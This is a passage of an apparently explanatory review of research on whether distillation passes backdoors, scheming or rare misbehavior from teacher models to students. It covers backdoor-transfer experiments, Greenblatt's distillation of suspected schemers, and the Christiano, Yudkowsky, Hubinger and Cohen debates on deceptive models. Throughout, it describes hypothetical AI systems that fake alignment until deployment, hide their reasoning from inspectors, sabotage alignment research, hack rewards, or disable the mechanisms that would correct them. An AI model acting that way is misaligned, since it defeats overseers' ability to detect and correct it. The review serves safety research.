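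When the trigger does appear in the distillation prompts, the student can learn the behavior from relatively few examples, because the teacher misbehaves almost every time. In *Inherited or Learned?*, 5% of 3,000 distillation prompts contained the trigger, and the student could learn the behavior from those 150 examples alone. The student's loss is lowest only when it refuses prompts with the trigger and answers the rest normally. Refusing 5% of all prompts at random would match the teacher's average rate but give a higher loss.

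Developers who don't know the trigger can't make sure that their prompts avoid it. An attacker's odd string of letters is unlikely to come up by chance, but a trigger that arose in training could be something ordinary, such as a long conversation or a request about taxes. Developers can't leave out whole topics that the student has to be good at. Even if the student doesn't inherit the teacher's response to the trigger, its own response will depend on how it generalizes, because it hasn't been trained on such inputs.

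### Probabilities that sampling hides

The sampling arithmetic doesn't apply to logit distillation, where the student is also trained on the probabilities of tokens that the teacher didn't sample. How much it learns from the smallest probabilities depends on the temperature.

If the student gives a token a probability of 10⁻⁹ and the teacher gives it 10⁻⁶, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's logit is about one in a million at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 10, with only two tokens to choose from, these probabilities would become 11% and 20%, and the slope would be about 9,000 times as steep. Hinton and colleagues show that at very high temperatures, distillation amounts to minimizing the squared difference between the student's logits and the teacher's, so a one-in-a-million token counts as much as a common one. They add that very low logits may be mostly noise, because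 the teacher's own training hardly constrains them.

Developers often match only the teacher's most likely tokens. Mansurov and colleagues used the top 1,000 at a temperature of 1, and Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, used the top 20. The student gets no information about tokens outside the list, just as it gets none about tokens that were never sampled.

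Logit distillation can still pass on behavior that the student never sees. Mansurov and colleagues found that it transferred refusals tied to a trigger, while training on sampled text did not, although neither group of students had seen an example of the backdoor. The teacher can give refusal a higher probability even in text where it never refuses. But De Muri and colleagues also used logit distillation, and most of the older backdoors they tested failed to transfer, so access to the teacher's probabilities does not guarantee that the student learns the behavior.

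### Dispositions and deliberate misconduct

When harmful acts come from a general disposition, the training data may contain none of those acts but still reflect the disposition. Mansurov and colleagues explain their results by distinguishing a broad property, which shifts the teacher's probabilities at many positions, from a backdoor, which leaves them unchanged wherever the trigger is absent.

Small shifts in common words can affect the loss more than rare harmful acts do. If a teacher's disposition raises the probability of some ordinary word from 50% to 51%, a student that misses this incurs an extra loss of 0.0002 each time the choice comes up. That is over 30 times the extra loss per answer from ignoring one-in-a-million misbehavior, so training will correct the word's probability long before it corrects the rate of harmful advice. Learning only the word preferences would be harmless,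 but the easiest way to reproduce thousands of such shifts may be to acquire the disposition behind them. Prasanna and colleagues found that students could pick up their teachers' hidden quirks even after the researchers removed every example that showed one, but much less so if the student came from a different pretrained model.

Deliberate misconduct raises a different problem. A teacher may expect developers to check the distillation data and therefore review all the code in it honestly. A student that is always honest would fit these data perfectly, but so would one that is honest only when it expects a check. Both would have the same loss, so more data of the same kind can't separate them. Which one training produces depends on factors that the first premise leaves out, such as the starting weights and the kinds of solution training tends to find.

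Someone who accepts the argument would expect distillation to produce the honest student, because the data can be explained without the extra condition. This seems reasonable for a fresh network that has seen only honest reviews. It is less convincing if the data include written reasoning in which the teacher mentions how likely a check is. And if the teacher expects no check, the data do contain the misconduct, as a review that reports no problems.

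### Choosing cleaner data

In Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt examines whether developers could use distillation on a powerful model that they suspect of scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. They would train a weaker model, which they are confident isn't scheming, to imitate records of the powerful model's work. Greenblatt calls such techniques mildly to moderately promising and thinks their low cost might make them surprisingly practical.

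Greenblatt mainly considers a student that starts from the same pretrained model as the teacher, though the student can also be a fresh network. Developers often make a pretrained model much more capable through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. They could then distill the result back into the original pretrained model, using a tiny fraction of the compute that the reinforcement learning took. His argument therefore assumes only that today's pretrained models are not schemers to begin with, which is a weaker assumption than that the student has no machinery for misbehavior. He leaves out methods that copy the teacher's internal activity or start the student from the teacher's weights, since these would give up much of the safety benefit. Distilling into a fresh network would take far more compute, because the student would also have to reproduce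 the results of pretraining. Greenblatt was unsure whether developers could match the pretrained version of GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model, by distilling into a fresh network with a fifth of the original compute.

Greenblatt argues that the distillation data can be cleaner than the data that produced a schemer, because developers have more choice the second time. To make the first model capable, they had to use whatever training worked best, including tasks with unwanted side effects. Once they have a capable model, it can easily produce examples on any tasks they choose, so they need only find tasks on which it shows the important skills without the bad behavior.

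His example is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Suppose a model did this so often during reinforcement learning that it became a schemer. Developers could fine-tune it to stop cheating on a limited set of tasks. The model might still be a schemer, but they could then collect its work on those tasks, remove any remaining cheats and train the student on the rest. If cheating made the first model a schemer, the student may not become one. Lee and colleagues independently arrived at a similar sequence, suppressing an ability and then distilling.

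Developers might not have been able to remove the cheats during the original training. Cheating may occur in a large share of the attempts, and a model can learn useful skills even from attempts in which it partly cheats, so discarding them all would lose useful training. Reinforcement learning would also favor cheats that the filter misses. During distillation the teacher is no longer rewarded for getting past the filter, so a less reliable filter may be good enough.

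Because each attempt takes few resources, developers could also distill repeatedly and compare the results, as long as they can tell whether the method is working. For example, they could leave out part of the data and see which behavior disappears.

Developers using iterated amplification have some of the same freedom, since they choose the questions and can discard answers. But each round is supposed to add capability, so they can't restrict the data to tasks on which they already trust the teacher.

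### One schemer or many possible agents

Greenblatt has a more speculative hope for cases where the student does pick up some of the scheming. The distillation data may be consistent with many different agents that behave alike on the training tasks but would behave differently elsewhere. A student trained purely to predict the teacher might end up as something like a random draw from these agents instead of one agent with a fixed plan.

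That could be much safer, even if all the possible agents are schemers, because they would not share a strategy and some of their strategies would be bad. Suppose one draw in 20 is a schemer that acts too early and gives itself away. A hundred independent tests would then have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of exposing at least one. A single coherent schemer that waits for the right moment would pass all hundred. In the terms of the voting analysis, failures that every copy shares would become failures that differ between copies, which the copies could outvote.

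Greenblatt expects a further advantage, because a schemer that the student merely predicts could not influence how the network responds to later training. A coherent schemer might be able to, for instance by behaving well in training without changing its goals. Developers could then train the student to imitate humans or a weaker, trusted model, which might remove the prediction of a schemer altogether, and use a little reinforcement learning to recover the lost performance. He suggests labeling the two sources during distillation, marking the powerful model's work as coming from a potentially misaligned AI and the trusted work as coming from a fully aligned one. Developers would do the later training under the second label. But he warns that the reinforcement learning might bring the scheming back, because the student already knows how to imitate a capable schemer.

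The spread of agents might also never appear. The student may fit the teacher's habits so closely that it confidently predicts what the teacher would do in situations outside the data. It would then reproduce the teacher's rare failures, along with its strategy for choosing when to misbehave.

### Three ways it can fail

Even if its premises are true, the argument applies only when the misbehavior is missing from the data. It fails most directly when the data contain bad examples that nobody noticed. Developers would check the data in stages, starting with AI filters that take little compute and ending with human judgment, but some sabotage may be too subtle for any stage to catch. If the student has to be good at alignment research, the data probably have to include alignment research, which a schemer would have particular reason to sabotage. Even a few bad examples could cause the student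 to misbehave rarely but seriously in other situations. A schemer could also write examples that contain no bad acts but are meant to influence the student.

Greenblatt sees a possible way to catch such examples. At the start of distillation, the student is not a schemer but is too weak to recognize the sabotage. By the end, it understands the sabotage well enough to imitate it, but may lie about it. There might be a period in between when it understands what is wrong and would still say so if asked. Developers could lengthen this period by saving the suspicious examples for last. They could also train the student to be honest, and question it in a format very different from the one it is imitating. If the student points out an example and humans can see the problem for themselves, developers have direct evidence against the teacher and can remove similar examples before trying again.

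In the second failure, every example is good, but the precise choice of words across a large dataset carries a lot of information about the teacher. The student may develop a similar internal structure, with the same safety problems, because that is the best way to fit the data. Redwood Research considers this plausible. It contradicts the premise that training can't push a student toward misbehavior missing from its data, because training on good outputs can lead to a network that would also produce the bad ones. If the results of Prasanna and colleagues apply here, the problem could be worse when the teacher and student share a base model, which is Greenblatt's main case.

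The third failure doesn't depend on the teacher. Whatever made the first model a schemer may still be at work during distillation. For example, training might tend to produce schemers whenever it makes a model smart enough and rewards it for appearing to perform well. Then the data would not be all that shapes the student, as the argument assumes, and starting with a fresh network would not help, because training would produce a schemer again. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) contains a hint that good data don't guarantee a good model. Researchers repeatedly trained safe models on their own answers to harmless prompts, which they had selected with the help of a misaligned model. One model's score on a test of harmful compliance rose from 4% to 18%, while another's did not rise significantly. These models kept their old weights and were not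 schemers, so the experiment provides little evidence about a fresh student. If training does favor schemers, Greenblatt considers the case basically hopeless, especially if the result is one coherent schemer rather than a spread of possible ones.

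## How distillation can create misbehavior the teacher did not have

A student can misbehave even if the team it imitates never does. Training reduces the average mismatch between student and team on the questions developers sampled, but this can still leave a large mismatch on a single question or on questions outside the sample. Suppose a student matches a faultless team except on one question in ten million, where it recommends something disastrous. A million distillation prompts have about a 90% chance of containing no such question, so the student may look perfect. If people then ask it a billion questions, it will give about a hundred disastrous answers.

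The argument that a student won't learn what it rarely sees applies to good behavior as well as bad. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives several reasons why a model may do well on its training loss but act unsafely in another setting. For example, the inputs may change, or an attacker may supply the worst possible prompt.

The student can also cause the change itself, because in a long task it acts on the results of its own earlier steps, and one slip can take it into situations its teacher never encountered. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) cites a bound by Ross and Bagnell for this case. If a student errs with probability ε per step in the situations its teacher visits, it can make up to T²ε errors in a task of T steps, because an early slip can spoil every step after it. At ε = 0.1% and T = 100,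 that is up to ten errors, compared with 0.1 if slips did not affect later steps.

All these faults count toward δ, the error rate that distillation added in the voting example, but some are far more dangerous than others.

### Harmless errors and competent ones

In 2018 Christiano distinguished benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, the model performs badly because it doesn't know how to handle a new situation. In a malign failure, it remains competent but works toward a goal nobody intended. For example, a student that has never seen a question about ferries might give a meaningless cost estimate, which is benign. It would be malign if the student understood ferries and skewed its estimate to steer the human toward the plan it preferred.

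Benign failures can still do great damage when the stakes are high, just as human incompetence can. But they don't systematically work against what people want, and Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to rule them out on every input. He expected malign failures to be less common and perhaps avoidable even in the worst case. The distinction isn't always clear. If a model predicts what someone wants and then searches for the plan that best fits the prediction, a small prediction error directs a capable search at the wrong goal.

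Christiano was optimistic about malign failures because of how training produces competence. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, can make part of a network intelligent only if that part does something on the training data. A competent failure therefore has to use machinery that also runs on ordinary questions. This weakens the premise that a fresh network has no machinery for misbehavior, because a student that learns to plan on the human's behalf could use the same planning for something else. But it also means that developers can look for the problem while the network processes ordinary training data, without finding the rare input that sets it off. Christiano imagined aliens who breed humans to solve math problems. Tests would show only that the humans always solve them, but aliens who could read minds might discover that the humans cooperate out of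 fear and would stop as soon as they saw a way to escape.

Reading a network this way is still very difficult, and the alternatives have problems of their own. Testers who search for bad inputs may find that each new failure takes longer to uncover. If the Nth takes 2ᴺ seconds, a year of testing uncovers about 24 failures and a thousand years only ten more. Meanwhile, the network can encounter many situations that no tester thought of. A mathematical proof could rule out bad inputs entirely, but such proofs are extremely hard for large networks and require a precise definition of bad behavior. Even developers who can read the network may remove only the failures they understand if they retrain it whenever they see something alarming. Christiano would have them treat even one such discovery as a near miss and seriously rework the project, unless they had great confidence in their methods.

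### How exact the imitation has to be

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, thought the great attraction of imitation was that a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy. The copy would do nothing that the original wouldn't. With other training methods, developers check whether a model does what they asked, but not whether it also does something else. For example, they can easily test whether a program solves Rubik's Cubes, but a program that passes might also manipulate the computer's memory to send out phone signals.

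In a 2018 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky asked how quickly this protection fades as the copy becomes less exact. A copy of Christiano that was only slightly less intelligent would probably be fine, but one that people merely couldn't tell apart from him could hide anything people can't detect. Exact imitation is also difficult. Playing Go so much like the nineteenth-century master Shusaku that no scholar could tell the difference is harder than beating him. Yudkowsky concluded that a student faithful enough to keep its teacher's good character might have to be intelligent enough to be dangerous itself.

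Yudkowsky expected real students to mostly match the training data but have "weird squiggles", where the learned behavior departs from the intended behavior on inputs that look typical. Image classifiers already have this weakness. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes adversarial examples, which are specially prepared data that look ordinary to people but that a network classifies very differently. Yudkowsky thought that no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove the squiggles. A powerful system would also encounter them without an attacker, because its own search for good plans produces unusual inputs.

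Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said his method didn't rely on it. He thought misalignment results from specific optimization pressures, so he wanted to start with weak models that contain no such pressure, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. He expected the imperfect students to "mess up all over the place", but in ways that made them less capable rather than hostile. But distillation is itself a form of optimization, and Christiano accepted that training a model for one goal is liable to produce a model that pursues another. He therefore still needed a way to catch this when it happens.

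For squiggles on unfamiliar inputs, Christiano proposed retraining the model whenever the inputs change, until the errors stop. The theory of online learning, in which a model learns while it is in use, gives some support for this. In favorable cases, a learner's average shortfall compared with the best available model shrinks like 1/√T, where T is the number of questions. Leaving out constants, that is 1% after 10,000 questions and 0.1% after a million. But this result doesn't determine when the errors occur. A commenter pointed out that a model may avoid errors in training and still make them after its release, and Christiano agreed. He was most worried about a student whose rare error is to disable the mechanism that would have corrected it, because the student could not be retrained afterward.

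He proposed making the search for such errors one of the team's tasks. Developers would repeatedly ask the team to find an input on which its own student behaves malignly, and these searches could make up about half of its work. The team needs to be good at the search only on average. If it overlooks a flaw in 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent, five attempts will all miss the flaw only once in 100,000 times. Another commenter objected that the team might be good at finding flaws in most students but consistently miss those in the student it has just trained. Repeating the search would then not help, just as extra votes don't help on an input where every copy fails. Christiano replied that a team that kept failing on the current student would be performing badly on average, so training would correct it. This works only if training can detect that the team missed something.

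Christiano and Yudkowsky did not settle the matter. Christiano put the chance that alignment methods would keep working as models grow at more than one in three, and believed Yudkowsky was over 90% confident that they wouldn't. He guessed that a large enough network with enough data would become robust to adversarial examples if developers trained it on them, and asked whether Yudkowsky predicted the opposite. A later reply to Yudkowsky pointed out that many adversarial examples exploit features that help a network classify images, even though people don't notice them. That would mean these adversarial examples have an identifiable cause that further training can address, though it doesn't show that the same is true of a student's goals.

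### A safe target and an unsafe student

Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* distinguishes outer alignment from inner alignment. Outer alignment concerns whether developers would like a model that did what they trained it to do. Inner alignment concerns whether training produces such a model.

In imitative amplification, the target is a huge tree of humans who consult one another, which Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". A student would reach it only with unlimited data, network size and training time. Hubinger thinks developers have a reasonable hope of making the tree safe if they choose and instruct the humans well, since every decision in it comes from a human. But a real student only has to match the tree's answers in training. It might do so as a learned optimizer, a network that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, and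 that goal may differ from its teachers' goal. Such a student could be a schemer, or in Hubinger's terms deceptive, and imitate its teachers perfectly until it can pursue its own goal instead.

Hubinger later gave an argument for why training might favor such a student, in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, an online post about the result of Cohen and colleagues. Let K be the length of the shortest program that describes something. An aligned planner and a deceptive one need much the same machinery for planning, so

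K(aligned model) − K(deceptive model) ≈ K(aligned goal) − K(deceptive goal)

The aligned model has to contain everything its teachers care about, which probably takes a long description. The deceptive model can have almost any goal, however simple, because it can work out that behaving well during training serves that goal. If each extra bit of description halves the chance that training finds a model, a goal ten bits shorter makes the deceptive model about a thousand times as likely. Whether gradient descent favors short descriptions this strongly is an open question.

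Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, replied that a model must be able to distinguish training from use to behave well in training alone. She suggested training it on artificial environments drawn from a range broad enough to include the real one. Hubinger doubted that this would produce a competitive model. A model with access to text from the internet can pick up clues about whether it is in use, such as the date or whether anyone has factored a very large number. Developers who don't know the factors can't fake that last clue in a test.

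A student that imitates well can still be deceptive, so Hubinger adds oversight. With intermittent oversight, the team inspects the student every time developers update the model it imitates, using adversarial attacks and tools that reveal the student's internal workings. The inspections have to be frequent enough to catch deception when it first appears, since an established deceiver may hide its reasoning. The team is at least as strong as any model the student imitated, but the student can become stronger than those models if it finds a more compact way to do their work. It has to find one for distillation to save enough computation to be worthwhile.

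Relaxed adversarial training makes the inspection part of the loss. The student then minimizes

L(imitation) + λ · P(catastrophe)

where the team estimates the probability of a catastrophe and λ sets its weight. This pushes the student away from deception throughout training, ideally before any develops. It might also teach the student to satisfy the inspectors without being safe, by making its workings harder to read. Hubinger therefore suggests checking for a simpler property that would exclude deception, such as myopia. A myopic student chooses each answer by how closely it matches what HCH would say and gives no weight to what the answer will cause. Developers would still have to verify this in a network they only partly understand.

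### A student that asks when it is unsure

Cohen and colleagues take another approach and have the student ask for help whenever plausible models of its teacher disagree. Their student starts with a large set of candidate models and weights them by how well they have predicted the teacher's actions so far. Before each action, it consults the leading candidates. A candidate counts as leading if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the candidates above it, so a smaller α lets in more of them. The student then gives each action the lowest probability that any leading candidate gives it:

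p(a) = min π(a | h)

Here h is everything that has happened so far, and the minimum runs over the leading candidates π. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the student uses the remainder as its probability of asking the teacher:

P(ask) = 1 − Σ p(a)

Suppose one leading candidate gives a 90% probability that the team will approve a design and 10% that it will reject it, while another gives 60% and 40%. The student approves the design with a probability of 60%, rejects it with a probability of 10%, and asks the team the remaining 30% of the time. If any leading candidate gives an action a probability of zero, the student never takes that action on its own. Even a thousand treacherous candidates, which would win a majority vote, can't make the student sabotage anything as long as the true model of the team is also among the leading candidates.

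The researchers tested this on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant needs a Michelin star, and the agent says yes to each with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. With three clients and four choices for each, there are 3¹², or 531,441, candidate models. Clients quit if the recommendations clearly stop following their preferences. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the student asked the agent for about 487 recommendations per run, about 4% of those it had to make, and no client ever quit.

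The proofs cover a student that learns on the job in a world that never restarts. Let w be the weight that the true model of the teacher has at the start. With a probability of at least 1 − α/w, the true model always stays among the leaders. The student's chance of asking falls toward zero over time, because the expected sum of its cubed values is at most

|A| (24/w + 12) / α³

where |A| is the number of possible actions. And if the teacher would almost never have caused some event, the student's chance of causing it while the true model stays among the leaders also has an upper limit.

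These limits are extremely loose. For the travel agent, with α at 10⁻¹⁴ and equal starting weights, the limit on the sum is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The limit on bad events is hardly tighter. Even in an easy case with one step, two possible actions, a true model that starts with half the weight, and α = 0.01, the limit drops below 100% only for events that the teacher would cause with a probability under about 10⁻²¹⁴. So the theorem is useful for acts that the teacher would never commit, but almost useless for acts that it would commit once in a billion times. Cohen and colleagues suspect that better limits are possible.

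They also name two main weaknesses. The true model of the teacher has to be among the candidates, which is unrealistic in many settings, and developers have to choose α well below w without knowing w. The limits on events also hold only if an action has the same effect whether the student or the teacher chose it. The teacher has to remain available because the student may need to ask at any time. In iterated amplification, the team could answer its questions. Hubinger's version allows something similar, since the human can step in more often when the model is uncertain.

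### From ideal candidates to real networks

A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* showed what happens when α is too large. In the example, there are ten billion equally likely candidate models, and all but the true one plan to behave perfectly until their first opportunity to kill the teacher, then take it. At α = 10⁻⁴, only 10,000 candidates count as leaders, so the true model is almost certainly not among them and nothing stops the attack. Afterward, the student asks the teacher for help, gets no response because the teacher is dead, and learns that doing nothing was the right policy all along. If α is below one in ten billion, every candidate is a leader and the true model blocks the attack.

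A small α makes the student ask more often, and another commenter argued that the number of questions could be impossibly large. Suppose there are N candidates and N decisions. At one unknown decision, all the wrong candidates recommend the same catastrophe. At each of the others, a single wrong candidate recommends against the right action. The student can't tell these cases apart, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w, and w could be astronomically small for a model as complex as a person.

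Cohen replied that most wrong candidates would fail quickly in practice. If half of them mispredict the next observation, each question halves the field, and 100 questions can eliminate all but one in 2¹⁰⁰. Only treacherous candidates that predict the teacher well would survive this phase. Kosoy sketched an algorithm for a teacher that always acts the same way in the same situation. It needs roughly

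log(1/m) + m/w

questions, where m is the total starting weight of the treacherous candidates. If m is one in a thousand and w is one in a million, that is about a thousand questions. But the commenter thought that m/w might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make the method useless.

The disagreement was about whether the true model or a treacherous one has the shorter description. Cohen guessed the true model, since a treacherous model has to predict the teacher correctly and also decide when to betray it. The commenter answered that a treacherous model might be shorter because it doesn't have to store a description of the teacher. It could derive that description by reasoning, much as a short program can generate a long one.

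Hubinger's objection was more practical. The guarantee depends on having many candidates, but gradient descent produces only one network, the one whose goals are in doubt. Developers could train several students from different random starting weights and send a question to the team whenever the students disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite experiments with robots and other agents in which deferring to the teacher in these cases made imitation more robust. But if all the students share a flaw, as voting copies can, they will agree and the question won't reach the team. Cohen accepted this and claimed only a theoretical solution, for an ideal reasoner that weighs every candidate. Another commenter asked whether the student would drift further with each distillation step in iterated amplification. Cohen thought the limits for successive steps could be chained together but said they would definitely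 grow.

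## What backdoor experiments show

To measure how much rare misbehavior a student inherits, researchers need a teacher that misbehaves rarely but predictably. If a teacher gave harmful advice once in a million answers, researchers would have to collect many millions of answers from each student to estimate the retention rate r. A backdoor avoids this problem because researchers know its trigger. They can leave the trigger out of the distillation data, add it to a few hundred test prompts, and count how often the student misbehaves.

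### What a planted backdoor stands for

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares a backdoored model with a deceptive one. On ordinary inputs, both are almost indistinguishable from a good model. The backdoored model misbehaves when its input contains a trigger an attacker chose, while the deceptive model misbehaves when it detects signs that training is over.

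ARC turned the comparison into a game. An attacker picks a normal function f and a backdoored function g, which disagree on a trigger and on at most a small fraction ε of ordinary inputs. A defender receives either f with an ordinary input or g with the trigger, and must work out which function it received. ARC proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with high confidence if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension. The VC dimension determines how many samples it takes to learn functions of this kind, and for a neural network it is similar to the number of parameters.

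The winning strategy is a formal version of the argument that a student won't learn what it rarely sees. The defender trains several students on samples from the suspect function and lets them vote. Each student needs roughly d samples, which include about εd inputs where f and g disagree. If εd is far below 1, most students never see such an input and learn something close to f. When the vote differs from the suspect function's output, the defender has probably found the trigger.

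ARC doubts that this would work against a deceptive model. In the game, the trigger is chosen at random before the attacker designs g, whereas a deceptive model works out for itself when to misbehave. The new students might also become deceptive for the same reasons as the first model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), which contains the proofs, therefore describes learning-based defenses as unsatisfying for this purpose.

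The experiments have a similar weakness, because researchers train the misbehavior into the teacher by example. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues point out in *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) that experiments on such a model can't show whether scheming would arise or grow in training that never demonstrates it. The post *three types of model organism* classes sleeper agents, the best-known backdoored language models, as worst cases for testing safety methods. Models can also develop something like a backdoor without being deliberately given one, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes misbehavior that models learn incidentally from their training data and show only in certain contexts.

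It is hard to tell which way this biases the results. A planted backdoor comes from hundreds of examples that pair the same trigger with the same response, so it may be unusually separate from the model's other behavior. Misbehavior that grew out of a model's goals might affect more of its outputs, which would make it easier to inherit. But a scheming teacher could also adapt to distillation by choosing its answers based on how they would affect the student, which a planted backdoor can't do.

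### Clean and synthetic images

Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) ran an early comparison on image classifiers in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*. They planted a different backdoor in each of ten teachers, so that adding a pattern to a picture made the teacher give it a fixed label. They then distilled each teacher in four ways. No backdoor transferred when students learned from 10,000 clean images of the kind the teacher had trained on. The other three methods are meant for developers who don't have such images, and with these, between three and eight of the ten triggers worked on the student more than 90% of the time.

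All four methods trained students on the teacher's probabilities, so the difference came from the images. Two methods create synthetic images by searching for ones on which the teacher's and student's predictions differ. When the trigger is present, a student without the backdoor makes very different predictions from its teacher, so this search can find something like the trigger. The third method used patches cut from a single picture, which contained no triggers and were made without using the teacher. Some backdoors still transferred, and Hong and colleagues concluded that the teacher's probabilities could carry a backdoor even without the trigger in the images.

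Iterated amplification could run into the first problem if it trains the student on questions where the student and the team disagree. Choosing questions this way is a sensible way to find what the student still has to learn, but it would also select questions on which only the team misbehaves. Training on the team's answers would then teach the student to misbehave too.

### Sampled text and probabilities

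Mansurov and colleagues ran a similar comparison with language models, but varied how much of the teacher's output the student received. Their teachers were Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B, whose names give their approximate size in billions of parameters. Each teacher had one student that started from the same model as the teacher and one that was smaller, Qwen3-0.6B or Gemma-2B.

They distilled each teacher in four ways, combining two kinds of prompt with two kinds of training. The prompts were either 3,000 questions from Dolly, a public collection of instructions, or 3,000 requests to continue a list of numbers. For each kind of prompt, they trained one student on text sampled from the teacher and another on the teacher's probabilities for the same text. None of the data showed the teacher refusing in response to a trigger. The table gives the percentage of triggered prompts that each model refused.

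| Student | Teacher | Student before distillation | Number lists, sampled text | Number lists, logits | Instructions, sampled text | Instructions, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99 | 0 | 0.5 | 9 | 3 | 69 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99 | 0 | 0 | 6.5 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemma-4B | 100 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 100 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 56.5 |

When students were trained on sampled text, r was close to zero. When they were trained by logit distillation on ordinary instructions, it ranged from about 0.2 to 0.86. The logit-distilled students refused only 4 to 6% of the same prompts without the trigger, so they had not simply become more likely to refuse everything.

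These figures are for the trigger that transferred best of the four, and its design was meant to survive distillation. The others were the word "BadMagic" and two five-digit numbers. For these three, logit distillation on instructions produced refusal rates between 6.5% and 46%, averaging 22%. Distillation on sampled text did not pass on any of the four triggers. Across all triggers, students trained on sampled text refused 1.7% of triggered prompts, slightly less than the 2.2% that the same models refused before distillation.

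The students never used the teacher's exact refusal sentence, so Mansurov and colleagues had another language model judge which answers were refusals. It agreed with human labels on 49 of 50 answers. Some students made up reasons for refusing, which a reviewer could easily mistake for sensible caution. One declined to write a database query because "BadMagic" was not valid syntax. Another, asked for the five best countries to visit "19152" in the world, suggested that the year was a typo.

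### Why sampled text left the backdoor behind

The same four channels did pass on knowledge of a test. Mansurov and colleagues trained other teachers on graduate-level science questions from GPQA, including the ones they later used to test the students. The students' average score was 26.3% before distillation. It rose to 29.4% after training on sampled number lists, which contained no science, and to 31.1% after training on sampled answers to ordinary instructions.

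Mansurov and colleagues explain the contrast by distinguishing a broad property from a backdoor. Learning the test causes small shifts that can add up over thousands of samples, while a backdoor leaves almost no trace in samples without the trigger.

The contrast is less sharp than it sounds. Training on the test raised the Qwen teacher's score by 32 percentage points, and the student of the same size gained only 3 of these through sampled text. That is an r of about 0.1, compared with 0.03 or less for the backdoor. Some of the gain also didn't come from the teacher's training on the test. The smallest student improved by 2 points when it learned from number lists written by a teacher that had never trained on GPQA, and by 3.5 points when the teacher had, a difference of three questions out of 198. The evidence is stronger for answers to ordinary instructions, where the difference was ten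 questions, and for a second science test, where it was 8 to 9 points for both kinds of sampled text. Most of the results come from a single training run each.

The backdoor also affected the teacher's outputs when the trigger was absent. The Qwen teachers refused about 5% of prompts without a trigger, compared with 0.5% for the original model. On such prompts, they were also much more likely to complete the refusal sentence, giving its tokens an average probability of about 76%, compared with less than 1% for the original model. Logit distillation can pick up such changes even from answers where the teacher doesn't refuse.

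This still doesn't explain how a student would learn which word should trigger a refusal. Some students may not have learned the specific word, and may instead refuse whenever a prompt contains something that looks out of place. Mansurov and colleagues can't rule this out, because they tested their students with and without the trigger but not with other odd words.

### More samples

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, show that sampled text can carry a backdoor if there is enough of it. They trained teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. The students shared a base model with their teachers and saw only number lists. After logit distillation on about 90,000 lists, they gave French answers to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names. The rate ranged from 15% to 38.8% across three students,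 although the researchers had favored transfer by keeping only the half of the lists most typical of the teacher.

A student trained on sampled lists needed far more data. It first answered a woman's name in French after about 3.4 million examples, over a thousand times as many as Mansurov and colleagues used. The rate of such answers reached 17% but fell to 8.5% by the end of training. This is consistent with the two losses having the same target when samples are unlimited, so the channel matters most when the dataset is small.

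Research on deliberate attacks also gives reason for caution. De Muri and colleagues found that many backdoors failed to transfer, but some survived distillation on harmless data. *Taught Well Learned Ill* shows that a teacher can pass tests for backdoors and still produce a backdoored student.

### When the prompts contain the trigger

The channel matters less once the trigger appears in the distillation prompts. In *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put the trigger in 2% of prompts and measured backdoor success rates of 57% for sampled text, 62% for logits and 89% for a method in which the teacher scores the student's own text. Song and Zheng describe an attack in which the student learned harmful behavior tied to a trigger but got better at refusing harmful requests without one, so it may look safer than before.

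*Inherited or Learned?* examines exactly what the student learns in this case. The trigger was the string "tq", which made the teacher refuse an ordinary request. It appeared at a random point in the instruction in one version of the experiment and at the end in the other. The researchers distilled teachers from three model families, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, into students with 0.5 to 1 billion. They tested all the models on 120 instructions with "tq", with six other two-letter strings such as "zx", and with nothing added.

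The last comparison shows whether a model responds to the trigger itself or to anything unusual. Let A be the refusal rate with "tq" and C₁ to C₆ the rates with the other strings. The model's selectivity is

S = A − (C₁ + … + C₆) / 6

A model that always refuses when it sees "tq" and never otherwise has a selectivity of 100 percentage points, while one that refuses equally often with any of the strings has zero, even if it always refuses.

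The researchers also trained students without a teacher, using the same 3,000 prompts. They paired the clean prompts with human-written answers and the 150 prompts containing "tq" with the fixed refusal. The table gives average selectivity in percentage points.

| Model family | Position of "tq" | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Random | 45 | −3 | −1 |
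| Qwen | End | 0 | 51 | 1 |
| Llama | Random | 61 | 19 | 3 |
| Llama | End | 29 | 91 | 89 |
| Gemma | Random | 86 | 54 | 10 |
| Gemma | End | 87 | 80 | 77 |

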